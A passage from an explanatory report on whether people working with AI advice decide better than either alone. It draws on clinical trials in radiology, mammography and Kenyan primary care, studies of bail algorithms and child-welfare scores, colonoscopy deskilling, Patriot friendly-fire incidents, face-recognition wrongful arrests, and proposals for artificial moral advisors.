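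Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and newer models are far more capable. They say it is unclear whether better models would help users more or just widen the gap between the model's score and the user's. A model that asked about missing symptoms, as a doctor does, might get more complete information from users. It would also have to communicate its conclusions better, because most users received a relevant suggestion but many did not use it.

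### How radiologists weigh an AI's probability

Radiologists can give an AI the same image they see, so unlike chatbot users, they don't have to describe the case to it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how 227 professional radiologists used an AI's probabilities when reading chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For each possible abnormality, the radiologist gave a probability and decided whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The AI had only the X-ray. The researchers randomly varied what else the radiologist saw: the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

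Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest radiologists to judge every case, and counted an abnormality as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with those radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its area under the curve was 0.85, which means that, given a random patient with an abnormality and a random patient without it, the AI gives the patient with the abnormality a higher probability of having it 85% of the time. A formula that combined the radiologists' probabilities with the AI's reached 0.88, so some synergy was possible.

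When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved 18.3% closer to the AI's but, on average, no closer to the experts' answer. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average distance from the experts' answer by 4.0%. The radiologists could therefore use information that the AI lacked, and they took its predictions into account, but they combined the two badly.

In the average, gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. A confident prediction from the AI that an abnormality was absent helped radiologists, while an uncertain prediction made their judgements worse. The predictions also helped radiologists who were uncertain themselves, but worsened the judgements of those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

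Agarwal and colleagues explain this pattern by two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both came largely from the same image. In the paper's model, the second error, a form of correlation neglect, can make decisions worse. The first error cannot do so on its own, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, though not far enough.

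A radiologist who gives the AI too little weight can still overreact to it if she treats its evidence as independent of her own. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain abnormality, and that for one patient she puts the chance at 20% and the AI puts it at 30%. If the AI's evidence were independent of hers, it would multiply her odds by about 3.9 and raise her estimate to 49%. If the AI's estimate reflects only what she already saw, she should hardly change hers. But if she treats it as independent evidence and gives it half weight, she multiplies her odds by the square root of 3.9, which raises her estimate to 33%.

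Lack of effort does not seem to explain the errors. Some radiologists could earn a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus made no significant difference. All the radiologists had also seen 50 example cases with the AI's output before they began.

The researchers then used their data to calculate whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI's help, depending on the AI's prediction. They considered both accuracy and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most cases, the best choice was either the AI or the radiologist alone. Radiologists with AI help would be the best choice far more often if they correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own reading.

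This is an argument for deferral over advice, but the experiment did not test a system that defers. Radiologists might read a case differently if they knew the AI had handed it over because it was difficult. The AI was also an academic image classifier from 2019, and a more accurate one would change which cases are worth sending to a person.

### Mammography in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested AI in a working breast-screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women, whom the researchers randomly assigned to standard screening or screening with AI between April 2021 and December 2022. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the AI group, the AI first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those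 with a score of 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* describes. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, cancers that screening did not find but doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The last row of the table comes from an earlier report by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues on the trial.

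| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women (95% interval) | 1.55 (1.23 to 1.92) | 1.76 (1.42 to 2.15) |
| Sensitivity: share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% (76.4 to 84.2) | 73.8% (68.9 to 78.3) |
| Specificity: share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The researchers designed the trial to show that screening with AI was not much worse than standard screening, allowing up to 20% more interval cancers. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times that in the control group, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial therefore narrowly met its goal, but it did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The clearest benefits of AI were higher sensitivity and 44.2% fewer readings.

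The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation, because the published rates suggest that most of the additional cancers found with AI would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. The rates imply about 340 cancers found at screening with AI and 262 without it, a difference of over 75. Interval cancers fell by only about 11, from roughly 93 without AI to 82 with it. Finding the additional cancers early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up would be needed to find out.

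In the trial, the AI both determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them read it, so the results cannot separate the benefit of sorting the mammograms from the benefit of the AI's advice. They show that radiologists working with this AI did at least as well as pairs of radiologists without it, while doing far less work.

### An AI consultation tool in Kenya

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers provide much of the care. These officers have a three-year diploma and often see patients without a doctor. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to read the officer's notes during a visit. It shows a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for a minor one and red for a critical one. The officer can accept, change or ignore its suggestions.

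In an earlier quality-improvement study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. If the tool had the same effect throughout Penda, it would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, then tested whether patients did better. They randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the tool, which ran on GPT-4o, and 51 to work without it. The officers saw 9,691 patients in 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a higher level of care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Researchers phoned the patients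 after 3 and 14 days, and physicians who did not know which officers had the tool judged the reported problems.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it, but the interval ran from 0.55 to 1.08. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, for example, had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the group without it, while another had 90 and 585.

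The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If the true reduction was closer to a quarter, as the adjusted estimate suggests, a trial of this size could easily miss it.

The officers' records did improve. Physicians reviewed 2,000 of them and found that, with the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high (1.28 to 2.36) and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). Agweyu and colleagues consider this strong evidence of better care. However, officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so part of the improvement may come from the AI's writing rather than the officers' decisions. The trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use for patients with a fever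 or in the treatment of high blood pressure.

The officers may also have made too little use of good advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's responses that came with a red alert and rated 91.8% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. In at least 484 of these, the officer had followed some or all of the advice, because only 232 of the 1,000 responses were rejected outright.

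A tool can still matter greatly to an individual patient without noticeably changing the average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri heard signs of a heart defect in an infant, and a specialist later confirmed the defect. She credited AI Consult and said she would otherwise have missed it. Neither this case nor the trial can establish how often the tool prevents serious harm. In the trial, 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events could take more than 100,000 patients.

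Penda has high standards and already audits its officers and gives them feedback, so it may have had less room for improvement than other clinics. OpenAI provided computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no role in the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

### Why trials in real care leave out the AI alone

Neither MASAI nor the Kenyan trial had a group in which the AI decided without a clinician, so they could show augmentation (clinicians doing better with AI than without it) but not synergy (clinicians with AI also doing better than the AI alone). Even if the tool had halved treatment failures at Penda, GPT-4o might have done better or much worse without the clinical officers.

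One obstacle to testing the AI alone is ethical and legal, since a trial would have to withhold a clinician's judgement from people who may be seriously ill. Agarwal and colleagues note that the AI tools approved for clinical decisions in the United States mostly support clinicians rather than operate on their own. For a clinic considering a tool, the more practical question is whether adding it improves the care the clinic already gives, so the natural comparison is with current care.

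In primary care, it is unclear what "the AI alone" would mean, because AI Consult works from notes that a clinical officer has written after questioning and examining the patient. Without the officer, someone else would have to supply that information, and the chatbot trial showed that a lot can be missing when the patient supplies it.

In mammography, a program can assess the image directly, so researchers have tested AI alone on stored mammograms. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, an AI that assessed 115,973 past cases would have detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first radiologist to read each case. It would also have called back more women for further tests, 6.5% compared with 5.5%.

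Stored cases are an imperfect substitute for a trial group. In ordinary screening, women have a biopsy only if radiologists find something suspicious. If only the AI flags a cancer, the records may not confirm it unless the cancer appears later. When the AI misses a cancer that radiologists found, nobody knows whether a delayed diagnosis would have harmed the woman. Treatment decisions are even harder to evaluate, because the records show only what happened after the treatment the patient received.

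A mammography trial could fill this gap by having the AI clear the images it scores lowest on its own, then comparing the results with those of a radiologist who uses the AI. No equally simple arrangement exists for a clinical officer's work.

### From written cases to patients

A high score on written cases may not lead to better health, because someone has already selected the facts in those cases and put them into words. A written case might state that an infant has a heart murmur, but in Nairobi someone had to listen to the infant's chest. An AI's ability to interpret a murmur doesn't help if no one detects it, although the AI can help by prompting the clinician to listen for one.

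The scores also measure different things. In Goh and colleagues' trial, experts awarded points for the reasoning behind a diagnosis as well as for the diagnosis, which may favour a language model that can quickly list every relevant finding. Patients benefit only if the reasoning changes their care. Many get better whatever the clinician does, and others stay ill for reasons outside the clinic's control. In the Kenyan trial, about 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure, so even much better diagnosis could have improved the result only slightly.

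Researchers may also choose cases because they are hard, while most visits to a clinic are routine. An AI that is very useful on hard cases may therefore rarely help in a clinic, where the clinician also has to notice which cases are hard. A physician in an experiment has time set aside for each case and a reason to try the tool. At Penda, half of the visits lasted 11 minutes or less, and the officers did not have to act on what the tool displayed.

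Trials with patients take so long that the AI may have changed by the time the results appear. MASAI used version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared that version with the newer version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. For interval cancers, the share was about 45% with both versions. The trial's result for interval cancers may therefore still apply after an update that makes the software better at recognising the cancers radiologists already find.

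## Records of systems in use, from courts to air defence

When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, nobody learns whether he would have committed a crime if released. If an algorithm recommended releasing him, the court's records cannot show whether that advice was right. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which cases have a known outcome. This problem makes records of AI advisors in everyday use harder to interpret than laboratory results, where the experimenter usually knows the right answer to every case.

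An algorithm can look better than it is if the comparison leaves out defendants the judge jailed, since no one can observe what they would have done if released. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants, and 7 of them commit new crimes, a rate of 10%. An algorithm would also have released 70, but the judge released only 55 of them. If 4 of those 55 committed crimes, the algorithm's rate seems to be 7%. But the judge may have had good reasons for jailing the other 15. If 6 of them would have committed crimes, the algorithm's true rate is 10 in 70, or 14%.

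In *Man and machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on AI in criminal courts and concluded that these tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Two studies of bail hearings handle the missing outcomes differently. In one, the judge did better than the algorithm, and in the other, the algorithm did better than most judges.

### A field experiment with bail scores

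At a first hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge can release a defendant without a deposit or require cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that he will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A further formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from an experiment in which the judge received the scores and recommendation in about half of the cases, chosen at random.

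In the main analysis, a decision was wrong if the judge released someone who then committed a crime, or required cash bail from someone who would not have committed one if released without a deposit. Nobody can observe the second kind of error in a single case, but random assignment makes it possible to measure whether the scores changed how often it happened.

In a hypothetical example, defendants are randomly assigned to two groups of 1,000, and the judge sees the scores for only one group. The judge releases 750 people from each group. Of those released, 600 stay out of trouble in the group without scores and 620 in the group with them. Because assignment was random, each group should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. Releasing 20 more of them therefore means that about 20 fewer had to post bail unnecessarily. Releases followed by a crime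 also fell by 20, from 150 to 130. The scores therefore prevented about 40 errors, even though nobody knows how many of the 250 people in each group who had to post bail were harmless.

In the real experiment, the scores did not significantly change the number of errors. The table shows how often the judge and the algorithm agreed, using counts from a 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

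| | Judge without the scores | Judge with the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both favoured release | 510 | 543 |
| Only the algorithm favoured cash bail | 195 | 162 |
| Only the judge favoured cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Both favoured cash bail | 149 | 173 |

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without the scores and 76% with them. The judge required cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way. The scores therefore had some influence on who had to post bail, but the experiment did not find that they improved the judge's decisions.

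No defendant's case went to the algorithm alone, so the researchers estimated how it would have done. Where only the algorithm favoured cash bail, the judge released the defendant, so the outcome is known. The outcome is missing where only the judge favoured cash bail, which was less than 10% of cases. The researchers therefore calculated the algorithm's results under the best and worst assumptions about those defendants, which gives a range.

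Even with this uncertainty, the algorithm alone would have imposed unnecessary cash bail significantly more often than the judge did, and it showed no clear advantage in preventing new crimes. Which is preferable depends on how much weight each error deserves. For new crimes of any kind, the evidence favoured the judge if an unnecessary bail order was at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a crime. For new violent crimes, it favoured the judge if the order was at least 0.35 times as bad as a release followed by a violent crime. The researchers tried weights from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the evidence clearly favoured the algorithm. Llama 3, a language model given the same facts about each defendant, was also harsher than the judge.

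The algorithm may have done poorly partly because of where officials set its cut-off. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, far more often than the judge required it. A more lenient cut-off on the same scores would have produced fewer unnecessary bail orders but more releases followed by crimes. The comparison shows that the court should not have applied these recommendations automatically, but not whether the judge was better at telling risky defendants from safe ones.

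The data also cover only about 40% of the cases in the experiment, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration of their method, not as the final result. The same judge decided cases with and without the scores. If seeing the scores in some cases affected how the judge thought about the others, the comparison could miss part of the scores' effect.

### Judges who override an algorithm

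Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, removed the effect of the cut-off by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores. Under this comparison, a judge can do better or worse than the algorithm only by ranking defendants differently, not by being more lenient than its designers.

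The study covered a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, where bail judges see an algorithm's scores and recommendation but can override them. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. This makes their decisions easier to evaluate than sentencing decisions, where judges may pursue several aims at once.

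To estimate the missing outcomes, the researchers used the fact that defendants came before strict or lenient judges more or less by chance. Suppose that, among defendants with low scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 10% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 12%. Extending this trend to a release rate of 100% suggests that 14% of the whole group would misbehave if everyone were released. Repeating this for different score cut-offs gives the algorithm's expected misconduct rate at each judge's release rate.

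On these estimates, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rates. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

The result depends heavily on the extrapolation. If the researchers had only assumed the best and then the worst about every jailed defendant, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. The result changed little when they drew the line in other ways, or when they extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge and used bounds for the rest. It also changed little when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, so the weaker judges were probably not just pursuing a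 different goal.

The better judges were no more experienced than the weaker ones and had similar demographics and political affiliations, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in much the same way, but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors noted in the file. They were also more likely to jail unrelated, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more importance to demographic factors such as race.

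These findings support Meehl's broken-leg argument for a minority of judges. Most of the others apparently saw exceptions where there were none. But every judge in the study had the algorithm's advice, so the study cannot show whether the advice improved their decisions. The Dane County experiment tested this and found no significant improvement, though in a different court with a different algorithm.

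Recommendations can also affect decisions by changing who gets the blame. In Kentucky, bail judges received an algorithm's recommendation in some cases but not in others, so the economist Albright could measure its effect. Recommendations to be lenient made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that judges face less blame for a mistake if the algorithm recommended the same decision. The studies with mock jurors found the same incentive in medicine, but Albright's evidence comes from decisions about real people.

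### Child-welfare screeners with wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. From August 2016, a tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. It also labelled the highest-risk calls as "mandatory" investigations, though a worker could decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval.

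A technical fault then caused some of the tool's inputs to appear as zero, so workers sometimes saw a wrong score. Researchers could not ethically introduce such errors into the scores for real calls about children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked what the workers had done.

The workers took the tool's scores into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, but their choices matched its scores more closely afterwards. However, they did not simply follow the scores they saw. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. They investigated about the same share of calls that should have had the "mandatory" label, however low the displayed score was.

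Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, they investigated overestimated calls about as often as calls with a correct score. They investigated 66% of all calls labelled "mandatory" and 57% of those given the label by mistake. Before the tool was introduced, they had investigated 58% of the calls that would have deserved the label. The mistaken label may therefore have led to some unnecessary investigations, although many of these calls could have been just below the cut-off.

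The workers could correct for the fault without noticing it, because they heard the call and could look up the county's original records, which still held the right information. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this access was a key reason for the result. In terms of error correlation, the workers had evidence that the fault did not affect. The tool displayed only a score. If it had also displayed the faulty inputs, workers might have spotted the problem, or they might have trusted the display and stopped checking the records.

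The "correct" score in this study is the one the tool would have given without the fault, and it can also be wrong about a child. Investigations provide some independent support for it. Among investigated calls with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the agency opened a case for more than half of those with an underestimated score and 15% of the others. But nobody knows what investigators would have found in the families they never visited, so the study cannot show how many children the workers' overrides protected.

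### Colonoscopy after regular use of AI

The Allegheny workers had learned to assess calls before they had a score to consult, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. Experienced people might also lose a skill by relying on a machine, a problem known as deskilling. If that happens, an experiment that tests a person on their first day with an AI could overestimate how well they will catch the AI's errors a year later.

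Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, four Polish centres began regularly using an AI that detects polyps, and the study covered September 2021 to March 2022, according to Reiss, in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds*. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations done without AI before and after the change. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

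The share of these patients in whom doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), HMP Global Learning Network reports. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding one were 0.69 times as high as before (0.53 to 0.89). Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him, and speculated that over-reliance on the AI was part of the cause.

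The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could have caused some or all of the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advises caution about blaming AI alone. The researchers also stress the limits of their design, according to Scimex. A heavier workload after AI was introduced would by itself make doctors less thorough. The patients could also have differed in ways that age and sex do not capture. Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, so a lower detection rate could mean either worse examinations or fewer adenomas to find.

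Even if AI did cause the drop, the reason could be a change in habits more than a loss of skill, and the before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish the two. A doctor who expects the AI to mark polyps may search less actively, even on days when it is off. That habit might disappear quickly after a reminder, while a lost skill would take practice to recover.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study a "reassuring signal" about AI-assisted colonoscopy. An AI that repeatedly points out polyps a doctor has overlooked could teach her to see them. Researchers could test when learning outweighs deskilling by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then testing all of them without it. Neither outcome would settle whether hospitals should use the AI, since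 many trials have found that doctors detect more adenomas while it is on. But deskilling would matter when the system stops working or misses something the doctor has to notice.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, makes it possible to follow the error:

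1. The Tornado began its descent. Its flight path now met the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar.
2. A symbol on the crew's display indicated that such a missile was coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado did not answer.
4. The crew had about one minute to decide. They fired.

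The table sets out what else could have revealed the mistake.

| Possible check | Why it did not prevent the shooting |
|---|---|
| Encrypted identification signal | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably a power failure, which its crew did not know about |
| Unencrypted signal used by all coalition aircraft | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Wider picture of the airspace | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery |
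| Waiting for the flight path to change | Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system |

The inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the crew had practised recognising general threats, not false alarms. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence. The inquiry also found the computer's criteria far too broad, because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have.

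The crew's one check, for an identification reply, was weaker than it looked because the Patriot system already treated the lack of a reply as one reason to classify an object as hostile. Anyone who took the missing reply as separate confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice, much like the radiologists who treated an AI's reading of an X-ray as independent of their own.

Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. The crew trusted the system because they had been trained to, and even a sceptical crew would have had little to check it against within a minute. The American investigation, described in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's faulty equipment and found that the crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry listed eight contributory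 factors, including several decisions other people had made before the night of the accident.

In April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White (MIT Technology Review, *Preventing "Fratricide"*, 2005). The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that the military investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Involving more people did not prevent the mistake. Unlike the second person in the hybrid confirmation tree, people who all rely on the same classification can agree and still provide hardly any check on it.

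### Arrests after a face-recognition match

Police use face-recognition software to look for people who resemble someone in an image from an investigation. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined what officers did with the results. Police departments in 15 states gave the newspaper records of how they used the software in more than 1,000 criminal investigations, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*.

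The Post examined eight known wrongful arrests. Seven of the people arrested were Black. Fortune (2025), summarising the investigation, reports what the police had failed to do:

| Failure | Cases out of eight |
|---|---|
| Did not check the suspect's alibi | 6 |
| Did not collect key evidence | 5 |
| Ignored the suspect's physical characteristics | 3 |
| Ignored contradictory evidence | 2 |

Some officers described an unconfirmed result as a "100% match" or wrote that the software had "immediately and unquestionably" identified the culprit. Unlike the Patriot crew, police investigating a past crime usually have time to check an alibi before making an arrest.

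Sometimes police did seek confirmation, but in a way that was likely to repeat the software's mistake. The ACLU of Georgia, a civil liberties group, says that the software returns a photograph of someone who looks like the suspect, and police put it in a line-up with photographs of people who look less like the suspect. A witness then picks the person the software found. The group attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to such line-ups. In other cases, the only confirmation came from an officer who compared the two photographs already knowing that the software had matched them.

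Neither step is a good test, because the software already chose the person for his appearance. Suppose it searches a million photographs, and one innocent person in 100,000 looks as much like the suspect as the culprit does. About ten innocent people would pass, and any of them could also convince a witness. Evidence unrelated to appearance, such as proof that the person was somewhere else, could distinguish them from the culprit. This is the evidence that police most often failed to check in the eight cases.

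According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, Christopher Gatlin spent over 16 months in jail in Missouri after a reported misidentification, and the charges against him ended only in March 2024. Jason Vernau spent three days in jail in Miami on suspicion of cheque fraud. In Maryland, Alonzo Sawyer was cleared only after his wife provided evidence.

The reports show that officers skipped checks, but not why they did. The officers may have trusted the software too much, or they may have treated the match like any promising tip and would have been just as careless after an anonymous phone call. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare similar investigations in which the same name came from software in some cases and from another source in others.

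### The cases that nobody reports

The eight wrongful arrests do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many arrests were made using the software. The Post, quoted in Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025), says the eight cases "are probably a small sample of the problem", because most departments do not have to disclose when they use the software. The 1,000 investigations do not give the total number of arrests either, because not every investigation leads to an arrest and departments that release their records may differ from those that do not.

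The failures in the table also lack a baseline. Police did not check the alibi in six of the eight cases. If they skip that check in three-quarters of all arrests, then six out of eight is the expected number, and the software has not made them more careless. An inquiry into a disaster finds the checks that people omitted, but it rarely examines how often they omit the same checks when nothing goes wrong.

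Successful overrides are even harder to count. A detective who discards a match after confirming an alibi makes no arrest, and a missile crew that correctly holds its fire leaves no wreckage to investigate. Petrov's decision became famous because a nuclear war might have followed if he had trusted the warning. Most people who reject a wrong recommendation get no such attention and may never find out they were right.

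Many harmful overrides also never appear in case reports. If an officer dismisses a correct match, the crime may stay unsolved, and nobody traces the failure to her decision. A collection of such reports will therefore contain far more cases of over-reliance than of under-reliance, even where under-reliance causes more errors, as it did in the knee study.

A single well-documented case can still show that a safeguard is inadequate. The Tornado inquiry is strong evidence that a crew with the power to refuse may lack the time and information to use that power. It cannot show how often this happens, or whether an automatic system without a crew would have shot down more friendly aircraft. The Allegheny study could count both the errors workers followed and those they overrode, because the county had recorded the scores it displayed and the decision on every call, whatever happened afterwards.

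## Arguments that the pair is more moral or more accountable

When a decision contains a moral question that evidence can't settle, "more moral" cannot simply mean "more often right". For example, a hospital committee may have one donor kidney and several candidates with similar medical prospects, and disagree about whether age or waiting time should count for more. Nothing can prove that the committee chose the wrong patient in the way an alibi can prove that police arrested the wrong man.

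### What "more moral" could mean

People who defend the pair on moral grounds may have any of five standards in mind. The table applies them to a committee that allocates kidneys with an AI's advice.

| Standard | The pair does better if | What the standard can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Considered judgement | its choices match those the members would make with full information and time to think | careful people can hold unjust views |
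| Consistency | it treats similar patients alike | it can be consistently unfair |
| Rights | fewer patients lose their place for reasons such as race or disability | people disagree about which rights exist |
| Reasons | the members understand and can explain why one patient came first | good reasons can accompany a bad result |
| Answerability | a rejected patient can demand an explanation from someone able to change the decision | that person may still decide badly |

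A pair can satisfy one standard and fail another. For example, a committee that always chose the youngest patient would be consistent, but older patients could still say it had violated their rights.

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, which uses kidney allocation as its test case, looks for common causes of moral error: ignorance, confusion and bias. Suppose a committee member ranks a patient low because he missed appointments, then changes her mind on learning that he had no transport. Her first ranking was wrong by her own standards, and an AI that supplied the missing fact would have improved it. This approach needs no list of correct answers, but it cannot settle a disagreement between two people who are well informed, clear-headed and unbiased.

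### An advisor that applies the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, start from the fact that people often fall short of their own principles. Someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin end up. Someone committed to equality may still have racist intuitions that distort her judgement. The advisor they propose would work in four steps:

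1. The user picks a moral outlook, such as a Catholic or utilitarian one, or answers questions from which the software works out her values.
2. The software gathers the facts that matter under those values, such as how a restaurant's suppliers treat animals.
3. It ranks the options by how well they fit her values.
4. She decides whether to follow the advice.

This advisor is modelled on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", a hypothetical being who knows all the non-moral facts, can consider them all at once, and is impartial, unemotional and consistent. Firth's observer would give everyone the same verdict, whereas the artificial advisor's verdicts would all have the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

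A person advised by software that applies her own values could decide better than either would alone. She lacks information and consistency, and the software has no values to apply until she supplies them. If the software gets the facts right and she would stand by her stated values on reflection, its advice should bring her choices closer to her considered judgement.

However, a user may not stand by the values she states. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* objects that people's values often change and that they do not always recognise or state the ones they hold. Stated values also leave many questions unanswered. A user who says she cares about animals has not said whether she accepts free-range meat or how much more she would pay for it. Software that fills these gaps makes some of her moral judgements for her.

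Giubilini and Savulescu think that surprising advice would help users find such problems. If the advisor tells a utilitarian to give half her income to charity, she might decide to give a third instead, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian. She is working towards what philosophers call reflective equilibrium, in which her principles and her judgements about particular cases fit together. But this correction depends on surprise, and a user whose stated values are subtly wrong may get advice that never seems strange to her.

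An advisor that learns a person's values also learns their faults. It would help a landlord who prefers tenants of his own background apply that preference to every applicant. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that, without limits, their advisor would serve a psychopath as well as a saint. They propose using "moral filters", set with the help of moral experts, to stop it from giving advice such as to kill or steal. Such basic rules would not stop the landlord. A filter requiring equal respect might, but the experts would then have to decide what equal respect means, and the landlord would no longer be applying only his own values. *Limitations of Computational Morality* adds that proposals for artificial moral experts assume that moral expertise exists, which their supporters have not yet shown.

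People can also act worse by applying their principles more consistently. In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, but cannot bring himself to turn Jim in. An advisor given Huck's stated values would have told him to report Jim. Giubilini and Savulescu's examples mostly involve good principles and bad intuitions, and their argument is much weaker when the principles are bad.

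### An advisor that asks questions

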